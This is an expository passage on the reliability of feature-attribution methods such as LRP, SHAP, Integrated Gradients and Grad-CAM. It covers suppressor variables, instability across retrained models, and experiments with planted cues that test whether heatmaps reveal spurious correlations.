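Another proof concerns techniques that work backwards through the network, such as LRP. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt and colleagues show that many of them lose information about the layers nearest the output, which turn patterns into categories.

The reason is easiest to see with the LRP rule that uses only positive contributions (α = 1 and β = 0). Each neuron passes its relevance down in positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons, left and right. The left one passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the left neuron below and 40 per cent to the right one, and the right neuron does the reverse. An explanation of "happy" starts with all the relevance on the left, and an explanation of "angry" starts with all of it on the right. The share on the left then develops as follows:

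| Layers passed | Explaining "happy" | Explaining "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.496 |

Each layer mixes the relevance and shrinks the difference between the two explanations to a fifth of what it was. After three layers they are almost identical, although they began as opposites. Passing relevance down through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix, and a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting point to the same pattern and changes only its overall size. The heatmap then hardly depends on which category one asked about or on the weights of the later layers. Changing those weights can completely change the predictions, so a heatmap that hardly depends on them can't be a reliable guide to what the model relies on. Experimenters also find that the heatmaps barely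 change when they randomise the weights.

Negative shares can prevent this. If the left neuron passed 1.5 to the left and −0.5 to the right, and the right neuron did the reverse, the difference between the two explanations would double at each layer. *When Explanations Lie* accordingly finds that the problem arises only when a technique modifies the backward pass. Techniques that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box don't have this problem, though they may have others. Whether an LRP heatmap is affected therefore depends on which rule produced it. In networks without constant terms, for example, the ε rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, so it belongs with the gradient techniques.

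The proof describes what happens as the number of layers grows, but a real network has a fixed number. Sixt and colleagues therefore also measure how similar two relevance patterns become from the output towards the input, which shows how far they have merged in a particular network. Other researchers had already noticed that some of these heatmaps look alike for different categories, and had proposed changes to the rules to make them differ more.

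*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable reading, in which the heatmaps show what input information the network used in its decision rather than scoring individual inputs. It also notes that people have successfully used such techniques to find spurious correlations. This is possible even when the later layers have little influence on the heatmap, because a watermark can stand out if the early layers pass it on and suppress the rest of the background. But the heatmap may look much the same for "happy" and "angry", and then it can't show which of the two the watermark favours.

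## Correlated features: what attributions say when inputs carry shared information

The proofs above mostly concern scores that misrepresent the model. When inputs are correlated, a score can represent the model correctly and still mislead people about the data. A two-input model is enough to show how.

Suppose a label s is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Some noise n, unrelated to the label, takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 equally often. The model receives two inputs:

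x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Someone who guesses the label from x₂ alone is right half the time. With x₁ alone they are right 60 per cent of the time, because every value of x₁ except 5 and −5 is equally common with both labels. With both inputs they are always right, because x₁ − x₂ = s. An input like x₂, which by itself carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

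When s = 1 and n = 2, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. With a baseline of 0, which is also the average of both inputs, Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. The score for x₂ is faithful to the model. With x₁ held at 3, setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, and setting x₂ to 4 lowers it to −1, which reverses the prediction. But x₂ = 2 is equally common with both labels, so it is not evidence against the label 1, although a reader could easily take the −2 to mean that it is.

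Whether the model relies on the noise depends on what one changes. If n itself rises from 2 to 4, x₁ becomes 5, x₂ becomes 4, and the output stays at 1. So the model relies on the value of x₂ but not on the noise that x₂ measures. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use an equivalent example to question what it means for a model to use a feature.

They also give a medical example, in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will then use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or could know that it isn't and reject a model that works well. Similarly, a classifier of facial expressions might use the brightness of the forehead to correct for a shadow over the mouth, and an accurate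 heatmap would then highlight the forehead.

### Should a suppressor score zero?

Haufe and colleagues think an attribution should give a nonzero score only to features that are statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. They argue that people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, discover new relationships or find out what to change in the world, and that all of these uses assume such an association.

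Most common techniques lack the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the scores for a version of the example with normally distributed noise. If the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, x₂ has standard deviation s₂, and c is the correlation between the two, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

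w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score in this setting.

A technique called Pattern gives x₂ an attribution of exactly 0. Pattern replaces each feature's weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with s and n, the output equals s, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which contains only noise.

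Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested a wider range of techniques on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The label changes two patches, at the upper left and lower left. A distractor changes the upper left and upper right, and its strength is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right to subtract the distractor from the upper left, which makes the upper right a suppressor. For each of five signal strengths, the researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them.

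They then measured how well each technique's scores separated the pixels associated with the label from the rest. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random pixel from the first group scores higher than a random pixel from the second. Random scores would give about 0.5. The table shows results for maps averaged over many images, at signal strengths where the classifiers did well.

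| Technique | How it scores a feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and FIRM | By how the output varies together with the feature in the data | Close to perfect at the strongest signal |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | By extending Pattern to the layers of a network | Close to perfect at the strongest signal |
| Pearson correlation | By its correlation with the output | Next best, but more variable |
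| SHAP | By Shapley values, here with an option for correlated features | Moderate |
| LRP and the related Deep Taylor decomposition | By passing relevance backwards | Moderate |
| LIME | By a linear fit to altered copies | Levels off near 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | By how much shuffling its values increases the errors | Levels off near 0.6 |
| Anchors | By whether it belongs to a small set that keeps the prediction constant | Poor |

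LRP and permutation importance gave less weight to the lower left, which contains only signal, than to the upper right, which contains only the distractor. PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed best, but their map for a single image was nearly the same as their map for the average image, and it barely resembled the image it was supposed to explain.

### A property of the data or of the model

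These results show how well each technique finds pixels associated with the label, and that association is a property of the data. A map of the classifier's exact weights would score lower for highlighting the upper right, even though the classifier responds to those pixels, so a low score in the benchmark is not evidence that a technique is unfaithful. A technique could also score well without using the classifier, since, as Wilming and colleagues note, the covariance between each pixel and the label is enough to find the informative pixels in this setting.

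Wilming and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that a developer debugging a model may want to know which inputs influence its output. But they think studying a model without its data is insufficient, because correlated inputs can't vary independently in normal use.

Hiring is a good example of why the data matter. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove that attribute's influence from another input. Suppose x₁ is a test result that mixes ability with an irrelevant difference between two groups, and x₂ records that difference. The model x₁ − x₂ then measures ability alone. If a regulator saw x₂'s score of −2 and ordered the company to delete x₂, the output would start to depend on group membership.

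The regulator does need to know how the model uses x₂ before acting on its score, but a score of 0 would hide the model's dependence on x₂. If the source of x₂ broke and always returned 0, the model's accuracy would fall from 100 to 60 per cent. The regulator could not learn of this risk from Pattern's score of 0, but the score of −2 would alert them to it.

The association rule also works poorly for features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether two cues agree, and each cue is present half the time, independently of the other. Neither cue alone is associated with the label, so both must score 0 under the rule, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information in real images may lie in such combinations, and leave a definition for these cases to future work. For now, they suggest combining the two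 kinds of evidence, for example by keeping only the features that a conventional technique highlights and that are also associated with the label. That would suit a scientist looking for causes of a disease, but not someone who wants a full list of what the classifier relies on.

### Two ways to fill in missing features

There is a similar disagreement within SHAP over how to fill in missing features. Lundberg and Lee's original definition, the conditional version, draws their values only from examples that match the known features. Their shortcut, the marginal version, draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. Many papers call these versions observational and interventional, respectively. The two give the same result if the features are independent.

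Raised lip corners (AU12) and raised cheeks (AU6) often occur together in smiles. Suppose the strength of each movement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When one is at 1, the other is at 0.8 on average. Suppose also that a classifier outputs the strength of AU12 and ignores AU6. For a face with both at 1, marginal SHAP attributes the full output of 1 to AU12 and nothing to AU6.

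Conditional SHAP attributes part of the output to AU6, even though raising or lowering the cheeks alone would never change the output. Knowing only that AU6 is at 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. AU6 therefore gets 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for an average of 0.4, and AU12 gets the remaining 0.6.

For this reason, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour the marginal version. According to Sarpong and Commey, they argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version for applications in risk management because they are concerned that the marginal version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. With faces, it would pair one person's raised cheeks with another person's neutral mouth. If the training data contain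 hardly any such faces, the classifier's output for them may be arbitrary, but it will still affect the SHAP scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that marginal and conditional SHAP are both legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of 0 because the model didn't include it. Conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with the features the model did include. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could therefore help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

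One of two further experiments on when each version of SHAP works better used a model that predicts loan defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by their SHAP scores, and up to ten were set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. That is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal score equals how much the output falls when that feature alone is set to its average. The experiment therefore mostly illustrates what marginal SHAP measures and is only a weak test of whether it works better.

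The other experiment used real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to informative genes that the model did not use. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next, but it means a high score is poor evidence that the model uses the gene.

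Attributions that are "true to the data" in this sense can still fail Haufe and colleagues' criterion. In the suppressor example, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 are each equally common with both labels. Knowing either value alone leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1. Conditional SHAP therefore gives each input 0.5, although x₂ has no association with the label. The table compares this case with the AU6 score above.

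| | Suppressor x₂ | Ignored AU6 |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing it alone change the output? | Yes | No |
| Is it associated with the label? | No | Yes |
| Marginal SHAP score | −2 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP score | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Covariance with the output | 0 | 0.8 |

In these two cases, marginal SHAP is nonzero exactly when the model relies on the feature, and the covariance is nonzero exactly when the feature is associated with the label. Conditional SHAP is nonzero in both cases, so its score alone doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature or whether the feature is associated with the label.

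Chen and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2020) saw the existence of two versions as an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values to attribute outputs to features. That seems too strong, since marginal SHAP has a clear meaning as long as people know what it compares. The conditional version also requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes. This may be feasible for a table with five columns. For a photograph of a face, it would require a good model of what the rest of the face looks like given some of its pixels, and errors in that model would affect the scores.

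### Why rankings change when someone retrains the model

Correlation also affects which features a model comes to rely on in the first place. Consider two classifiers of happiness:

A = 0.9 × AU12 + 0.1 × AU6

B = 0.1 × AU12 + 0.9 × AU6

If the two movements always have the same strength in the training faces, A and B give identical outputs on them, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, can decide which one results. But on a new face with AU12 at 1 and AU6 at 0, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1.

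In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of the features can suit both classifiers. Their theorem concerns global scores, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many examples, and three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts the features in the same order as that model's scores.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
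- It is complete if it decides which of any two features ranks higher.

"Faithful" here means consistent with the attribution scores, whether or not those scores match what the model computes. "Complete" does not refer to scores adding up to the output.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another in which the second does. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Models A and B are such a pair for AU12 and AU6. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other. If the ranking is stable and puts AU12 higher, it does so for both models, but AU6 has the higher score in B, so the ranking isn't faithful to B. If it puts AU6 higher, it isn't faithful to A for the same reason.

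Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't necessarily help. With a correlation of 0.8 and both movements at 1, A's marginal scores are 0.9 for AU12 and 0.1 for AU6, and its conditional scores are 0.58 and 0.42. B's scores are the reverse in both versions, so the ranking still flips, although the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that the impossibility remains for conditional SHAP when the features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure.

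The short proof is hard to dispute, so the result's importance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold if the features are interchangeable in the data and a partly random training process treats them alike, because each ordering of the two features then has a probability of one half. The argument also requires that exact ties between scores be practically impossible, which the paper proves only informally.

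Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. The flip rate is the share of retrained models that put a pair of features in its less common order, so it can't exceed 50 per cent. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 per cent, because one feature was clearly more important. AU6 and AU12 change different parts of the face by different amounts, so a network may find one of them easier to learn every time. The only way to find out is to retrain the network and compare the rankings.

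### Instability is not unfaithfulness

A ranking that changes when someone retrains the model may still be correct each time. Classifier A relies mostly on the lip corners and B mostly on the cheeks, so an attribution method that ranked the features the same way for both would be wrong about at least one. This theorem therefore differs from the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns how little we may learn about a single model from its scores.

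Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with several correlated income features and 25 retrained models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection changed depending on the model. That would be troubling for an applicant, but each reason could still be accurate for the model that produced it. The paper also calls it a coin flip to audit a single model for reliance on a proxy for a protected attribute. This is fair if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about every model the company might train. If the auditor is asking about the model now in use, a different result from another model doesn't indicate an error.

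Instability does undermine conclusions about the data. A psychologist who trains one network and finds that it relies on AU12 can't conclude that the lip corners are more informative than the cheeks, because an equally accurate network trained on the same faces might rely on AU6.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common such instability is. They trained 20 models on each, using a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable.

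The 68 per cent figure counts datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, so a dataset with more features has more chances to qualify. Twelve of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 40 of the other 43. Caraker and colleagues consider the figure conservative, because a pair whose true flip rate is just above the threshold will often fall below it when measured on 20 models. But errors in the other direction are also likely. By their calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they behave independently, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 79 per cent.

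The survey also covers only tabular data and tree-based models. The closest evidence for neural networks comes from the breast cancer data, where 87 per cent of pairs were unstable across 20 small networks, compared with 37 per cent for the tree-based models. Most of this instability came from differences between the networks. SHAP estimates its scores for networks by sampling, which can add some instability, but only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable when the researchers repeated the calculation on a single network.

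### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, called DASH, that gives up completeness. DASH trains several models, averages each feature's SHAP scores over them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. For A and B, the average is 0.5 for each movement, so they tie. In a test on artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent.

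The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the true gap between their average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next, keeping the risk of a wrong order to 5 per cent takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. For the two measures of size in the breast cancer data, Δ is about 0.15 × σ, which gives 120 models. With 25 models, the flip rate for this pair was still 30 per cent. The paper reports that it fell to 0 with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so this is probably because every average used the same ones.

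Even a stable average describes the training process and may not fit any single model. If a company uses classifier A, a tie between AU12 and AU6 in the average would hide that A responds nine times as strongly to the lip corners as to the cheeks. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit, and for debugging a model already in use, they recommend reporting its own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

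## Experiments with planted features, where the right answer is known

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what a correct heatmap should look like, so people who define importance differently can each defend their own method. Researchers avoid this problem by adding an artificial cue, called a planted feature, to the data so that a model can do well only by using it. If a model does well but an attribution method attributes its predictions mostly to something else, the method is wrong under almost any definition of importance.

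### How to plant a cue

Simply adding a cue isn't enough. A network trained on X-rays with the cancer centre's timestamp could use the stamp, the tumour or both. In 2020, researchers gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a network trained on these pictures used only the backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animals alone as well as with the backgrounds alone. Their own procedure makes the cue unavoidable:

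1. They reassign the labels at random. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. At r = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original image can predict them.
2. They add the cue according to the new labels, for example by stamping every image labelled positive.
3. They train a network and test it on new images that went through the same steps. At r = 0.5, a network that ignores the cue is right about half the time, so a much higher accuracy must come from the cue.
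4. They compute heatmaps and measure how much of the attribution falls on the pixels that the cue can alter.

A high score in the third step is very unlikely to be luck. A network that ignored the cue would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of getting 95 per cent of 200 test images right.

Adding the cue to images can confirm more directly that a model relies on it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the cue to images that the model does not assign to the cue's class and count how many switch to that class. If more than 85 per cent switch, they treat the model as relying on the cue. They call a model normal if fewer than 10 per cent switch for every cue and class they try.

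Planted cues are simpler than natural ones. A watermark looks much the same in every picture and may predict the label perfectly, whereas a natural shortcut could be a mixture of lighting, camera and posture that has no name. When labels are assigned at random, the original subject of the picture also doesn't help the network predict them, whereas a network that could use a natural shortcut can also learn from real evidence. So a method that finds planted cues may still miss natural ones. A failure is more informative, because a method that misses a large watermark is unlikely to find something subtler.

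### Visible marks

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, gives a simple example. A small network learns to tell cats from cars in 32 by 32 pixel photographs, and every car in the training set has a white 5 by 5 pixel square in the top-left corner. The table compares this network with one trained on unmarked photographs. Its last two columns show how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell in the area set aside for the square, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time by chance.

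| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 63% | 56% | 92% |

Both methods pass when the square is present. In the last row, the highlighted corner is empty, but highlighting it isn't an error, because adding a square there would change the output. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy when the square is missing. That may be true here, but the test covers only one small network and a square that always appears in the same place.

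Zhou and colleagues found much weaker results with larger photographs and more varied cues. They trained 100 networks, each on photographs of a random pair of bird species that a network tends to confuse, with labels assigned at random. The cue was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks got more than 95 per cent of the test images right. In those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall on the region that the cue can alter.

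None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. They were the gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many slightly noisy copies of the image. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of its attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike, inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have put 40 per cent there. The other 31 per cent of SHAP's attribution went to pixels that were useless for predicting the label.

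The results also depended on the cue. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution shifted towards the mark as the network's accuracy rose during training, as it should. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which makes it less useful to an auditor, who can see large ones without help. For the other methods and cues, these trends were weak or noisy.

In another 120 runs, the researchers let the birds themselves predict the label to some degree, by raising r above 0.5. There is then no single correct heatmap, but one can calculate how a perfect network's accuracy should divide between the cue and the bird. Without either, accuracy is 0.5. With the cue it is 1, and with the bird alone it is at most r. The Shapley calculation then gives

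share of the cue ≥ ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

At r = 0.7, for instance, the cue should get at least 80 per cent. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other cues. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying in a method built on Shapley values, but the comparison is a little unfair. The formula divides the classifier's accuracy on all images among the features, while SHAP divides its output for one image.

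### Regions that cannot affect the output

One can also test whether a method gives credit to pixels that have no influence. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and cut the connections between them inside the network, so that each photograph has its own classifier. When a method explains the top-left classifier's answer, any credit it gives to the other three photographs is a mistake, including credit to the bottom-right one, which shows the same kind of object as the top-left.

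The score for each map is its relevance share, μ, which is the positive attribution inside a chosen region divided by all positive attribution in the image. For the top-left photograph, μ should be 1. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input came very close, as expected, because the output's slope with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, also did well. RISE, which covers many random patches at once, was less reliable, because a disconnected pixel can get credit for a change caused by another pixel under the same mask.

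Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same kind of object because it averages the output's slopes over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has a value of 4 wherever there is a dog, and the output's slope is 1 in the top-left quarter and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average slope, 0.25, so both dogs get a heat of 1 and μ is only 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the slopes, avoided the error.

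This failure matters less for ordinary networks. Many of them end by averaging each feature map over the whole picture, which makes the slope the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. Rao and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's reputation for tidy maps comes partly from explaining only the last part of the network. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the same late layer of a connected network, it located objects about as well as Grad-CAM did. Their test can't show whether a method highlights the correct pixels within the top-left photograph, since nobody knows which ones the network uses.

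### Blur, tints and missing marks

A heatmap shows where a feature is but doesn't identify it. If a network recognises a class by its blurred background, even the best possible heatmap highlights the background, and a reader could easily conclude that the network uses the scenery rather than the blur. Adebayo and colleagues planted a blurred background, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes in separate experiments. The attribution methods detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur, even for someone who knew about it.

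If only positive images have a watermark, a network can also label an image negative because the watermark is missing. A correct heatmap would then highlight the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to that place as correct in both classes, and criticise earlier tests that counted it as an error.

Even so, the methods often detected reliance on a watermark better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. LIME, for example, can grey out an existing watermark and measure the drop in output, but it can't add a missing watermark to test its effect. For a medical classifier, this could mean that heatmaps show why it called some patients ill but not why it called others healthy.

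### Cues that work in combination

The planted cues so far were single features. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) test whether attributions still work when a network's answer depends on several objects. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects in random positions on a black background. Each picture may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which makes twelve possible combinations.

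The rule for the labels determines what a network has to learn. There are two simple tasks and five complex ones. In one simple task, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In one complex task, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. To confirm that a network follows the rule, the researchers test it on new pictures of every combination of objects and compare pictures that differ in one object.

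They count an attribution as correct if its overlap with the relevant object exceeds 0.5. The overlap is the area that the highlighted region and the object share, divided by the area they cover together. For the large box, which has 100 pixels, they take the 100 brightest pixels of the blurred heatmap. If k of them lie in the box, the overlap is k / (200 − k), which exceeds 0.5 only if k is at least 67. They also measure the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, again with a threshold of 0.5.

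The table shows average results on this second measure, next to the results from the grid of disconnected photographs.

| Method | One relevant object | Several interacting objects | Credit to the disconnected photograph of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Almost none |
| Integrated Gradients | Above 0.5 | Just about 0.5 | Almost none |
| LRP | Above 0.5 | Just about 0.5 | Not tested |
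| Grad-CAM | Above 0.5 | Clearly lower | Substantial |

The averages hide failures on particular combinations. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded on every combination in a complex task, and it did so only on the task that needs both boxes. Even in the simple tasks, all methods gave less credit to the relevant object when irrelevant ones appeared next to it. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object in every task, so a reader couldn't have told which rule the network was following.

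Kim and colleagues arguably define the right answer too narrowly. In the last task above, a picture with only the letter B has the label 1, and they expect all the credit to go to the letter. But adding the small box would change the label to 0, so the network also relies on the box being absent. This objection doesn't account for the clearest failures, in which a method gave more credit to objects whose removal would have left the output unchanged.

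The black background probably helped the methods that multiply by the pixel value, since these always give black pixels an attribution of 0. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 0.5, even in the simple tasks. They therefore regard their main results as a rough upper limit on what to expect from real images.

### Planted words

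Text makes it easier to plant cues among real evidence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) adds artificial words to film reviews and online comments and tests which methods find them. The cue can be a single word that determines the label, a word that does so only when a second word is also present, or a pair of words whose order determines the label.

The artificial examples make each dataset 20 per cent larger, so the model still has to learn from ordinary language. The two types of model were BERT, a language model from Google, and the LSTM, an older kind of network. On test texts whose label depended only on the cue, models trained with the cue got at least 99.7 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on the original data. On ordinary texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models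 used the cue where it was available and real evidence elsewhere.

Bastings and colleagues measure what fraction of the top-ranked words belong to the cue and how far down the ranking a reader must go to find the whole cue. If the two words of an ordered pair rank first and fifth, the first measure is 0.5, because only one of the top two words is correct, and the second is 5. The second measure matters to a developer, who has to read down the list.

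Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even with a single word, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well on BERT. The results also depended heavily on small choices, such as the baseline, whether to explain the raw score or the probability, and how to combine the many slopes for a word into one score. Describing a method only as "Integrated Gradients" or "the gradient" is therefore too vague for judging how well it works on text.

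Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews to test two kinds of text model that have built-in explanations. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The first kind of model uses attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. Accuracy exceeded 97 per cent, but only 8.6 per cent of the attention went to articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words. The second kind selects a few words and then classifies the review from those alone. Nearly all of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label, the models selected some of those too.

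Because the results vary so much with the cue and the model, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned attribution method before analysing the real model. The developer trains another model that must use a known cue, then checks whether the method highlights that cue. This is sensible if the developer has a particular cue in mind.

### Cues that the auditor does not know about

Attribution would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether the engineer could discover this from heatmaps, they trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with and without planted cues. They compared heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of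 the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Situation | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the cue | The map for an image with the cue, and a map that highlights only the cue | Visible cues showed up, blur less so |
| The auditor sees only images without the cue | Maps from a model that relies on the cue and from a normal model | The maps did not reliably reveal which model had the problem |
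| The model ignores the cue | Maps from both models for an image with the cue | Maps could wrongly suggest that the normal model used it |

The false alarms in the last row show that an attribution can highlight a tag the classifier does not rely on, so confirming reliance requires removing the tag and rerunning the model.

The middle row is a severe test because an attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In practice, an auditor will often come across the tag by chance. If 20 per cent of the images have it, a random sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one tagged image. The auditor may still not notice that the highlighted tag matters.

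Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, detect a classifier's reliance on spurious cues. The participants judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was fit for use, and only some were warned about possible spurious cues. They saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, scores for named concepts, or the predictions alone. No type of explanation helped the people who hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible. SmoothGrad maps therefore didn't help even the people who had been warned, although attributions had seemed able to reveal a known, visible cue in the numerical comparison.

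*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply with a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and suggests that some may be effective. But an auditor needs more than a measurable difference between explanations of a good and a bad model. The auditor usually has only one model, with no clean copy to compare it with, and still has to recognise what is wrong.

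### From single heatmaps to whole datasets

These experiments from 2021 and 2022 mostly tested one heatmap at a time. More recent work looks for cues in the training images or combines heatmaps from many examples. This partly answers the objection that a test image may not contain the cue.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) planted a red square in the bottom-right corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not in those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal, whereas for the cat and car network it usually highlighted the empty corner. One picture isn't enough to tell which behaviour is more typical, but it shows that a heatmap won't always reveal a missing cue.

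Their alternative first measures how closely each training image is related to the test image:

S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

Here L is the network's error and ∇L is the list of the slopes of L with respect to the network's parameters. S is high if a training step that reduces the error on one image would also reduce it on the other. The method then computes the slope of S with respect to each pixel of the training image and draws these slopes as a heatmap. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

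Bacha and George also tested the maps by altering training images, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images from a standard collection of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20 per cent instead, it rose by 0.083. So the maps identify pixels that affect learning, at least over a single step. But the method requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

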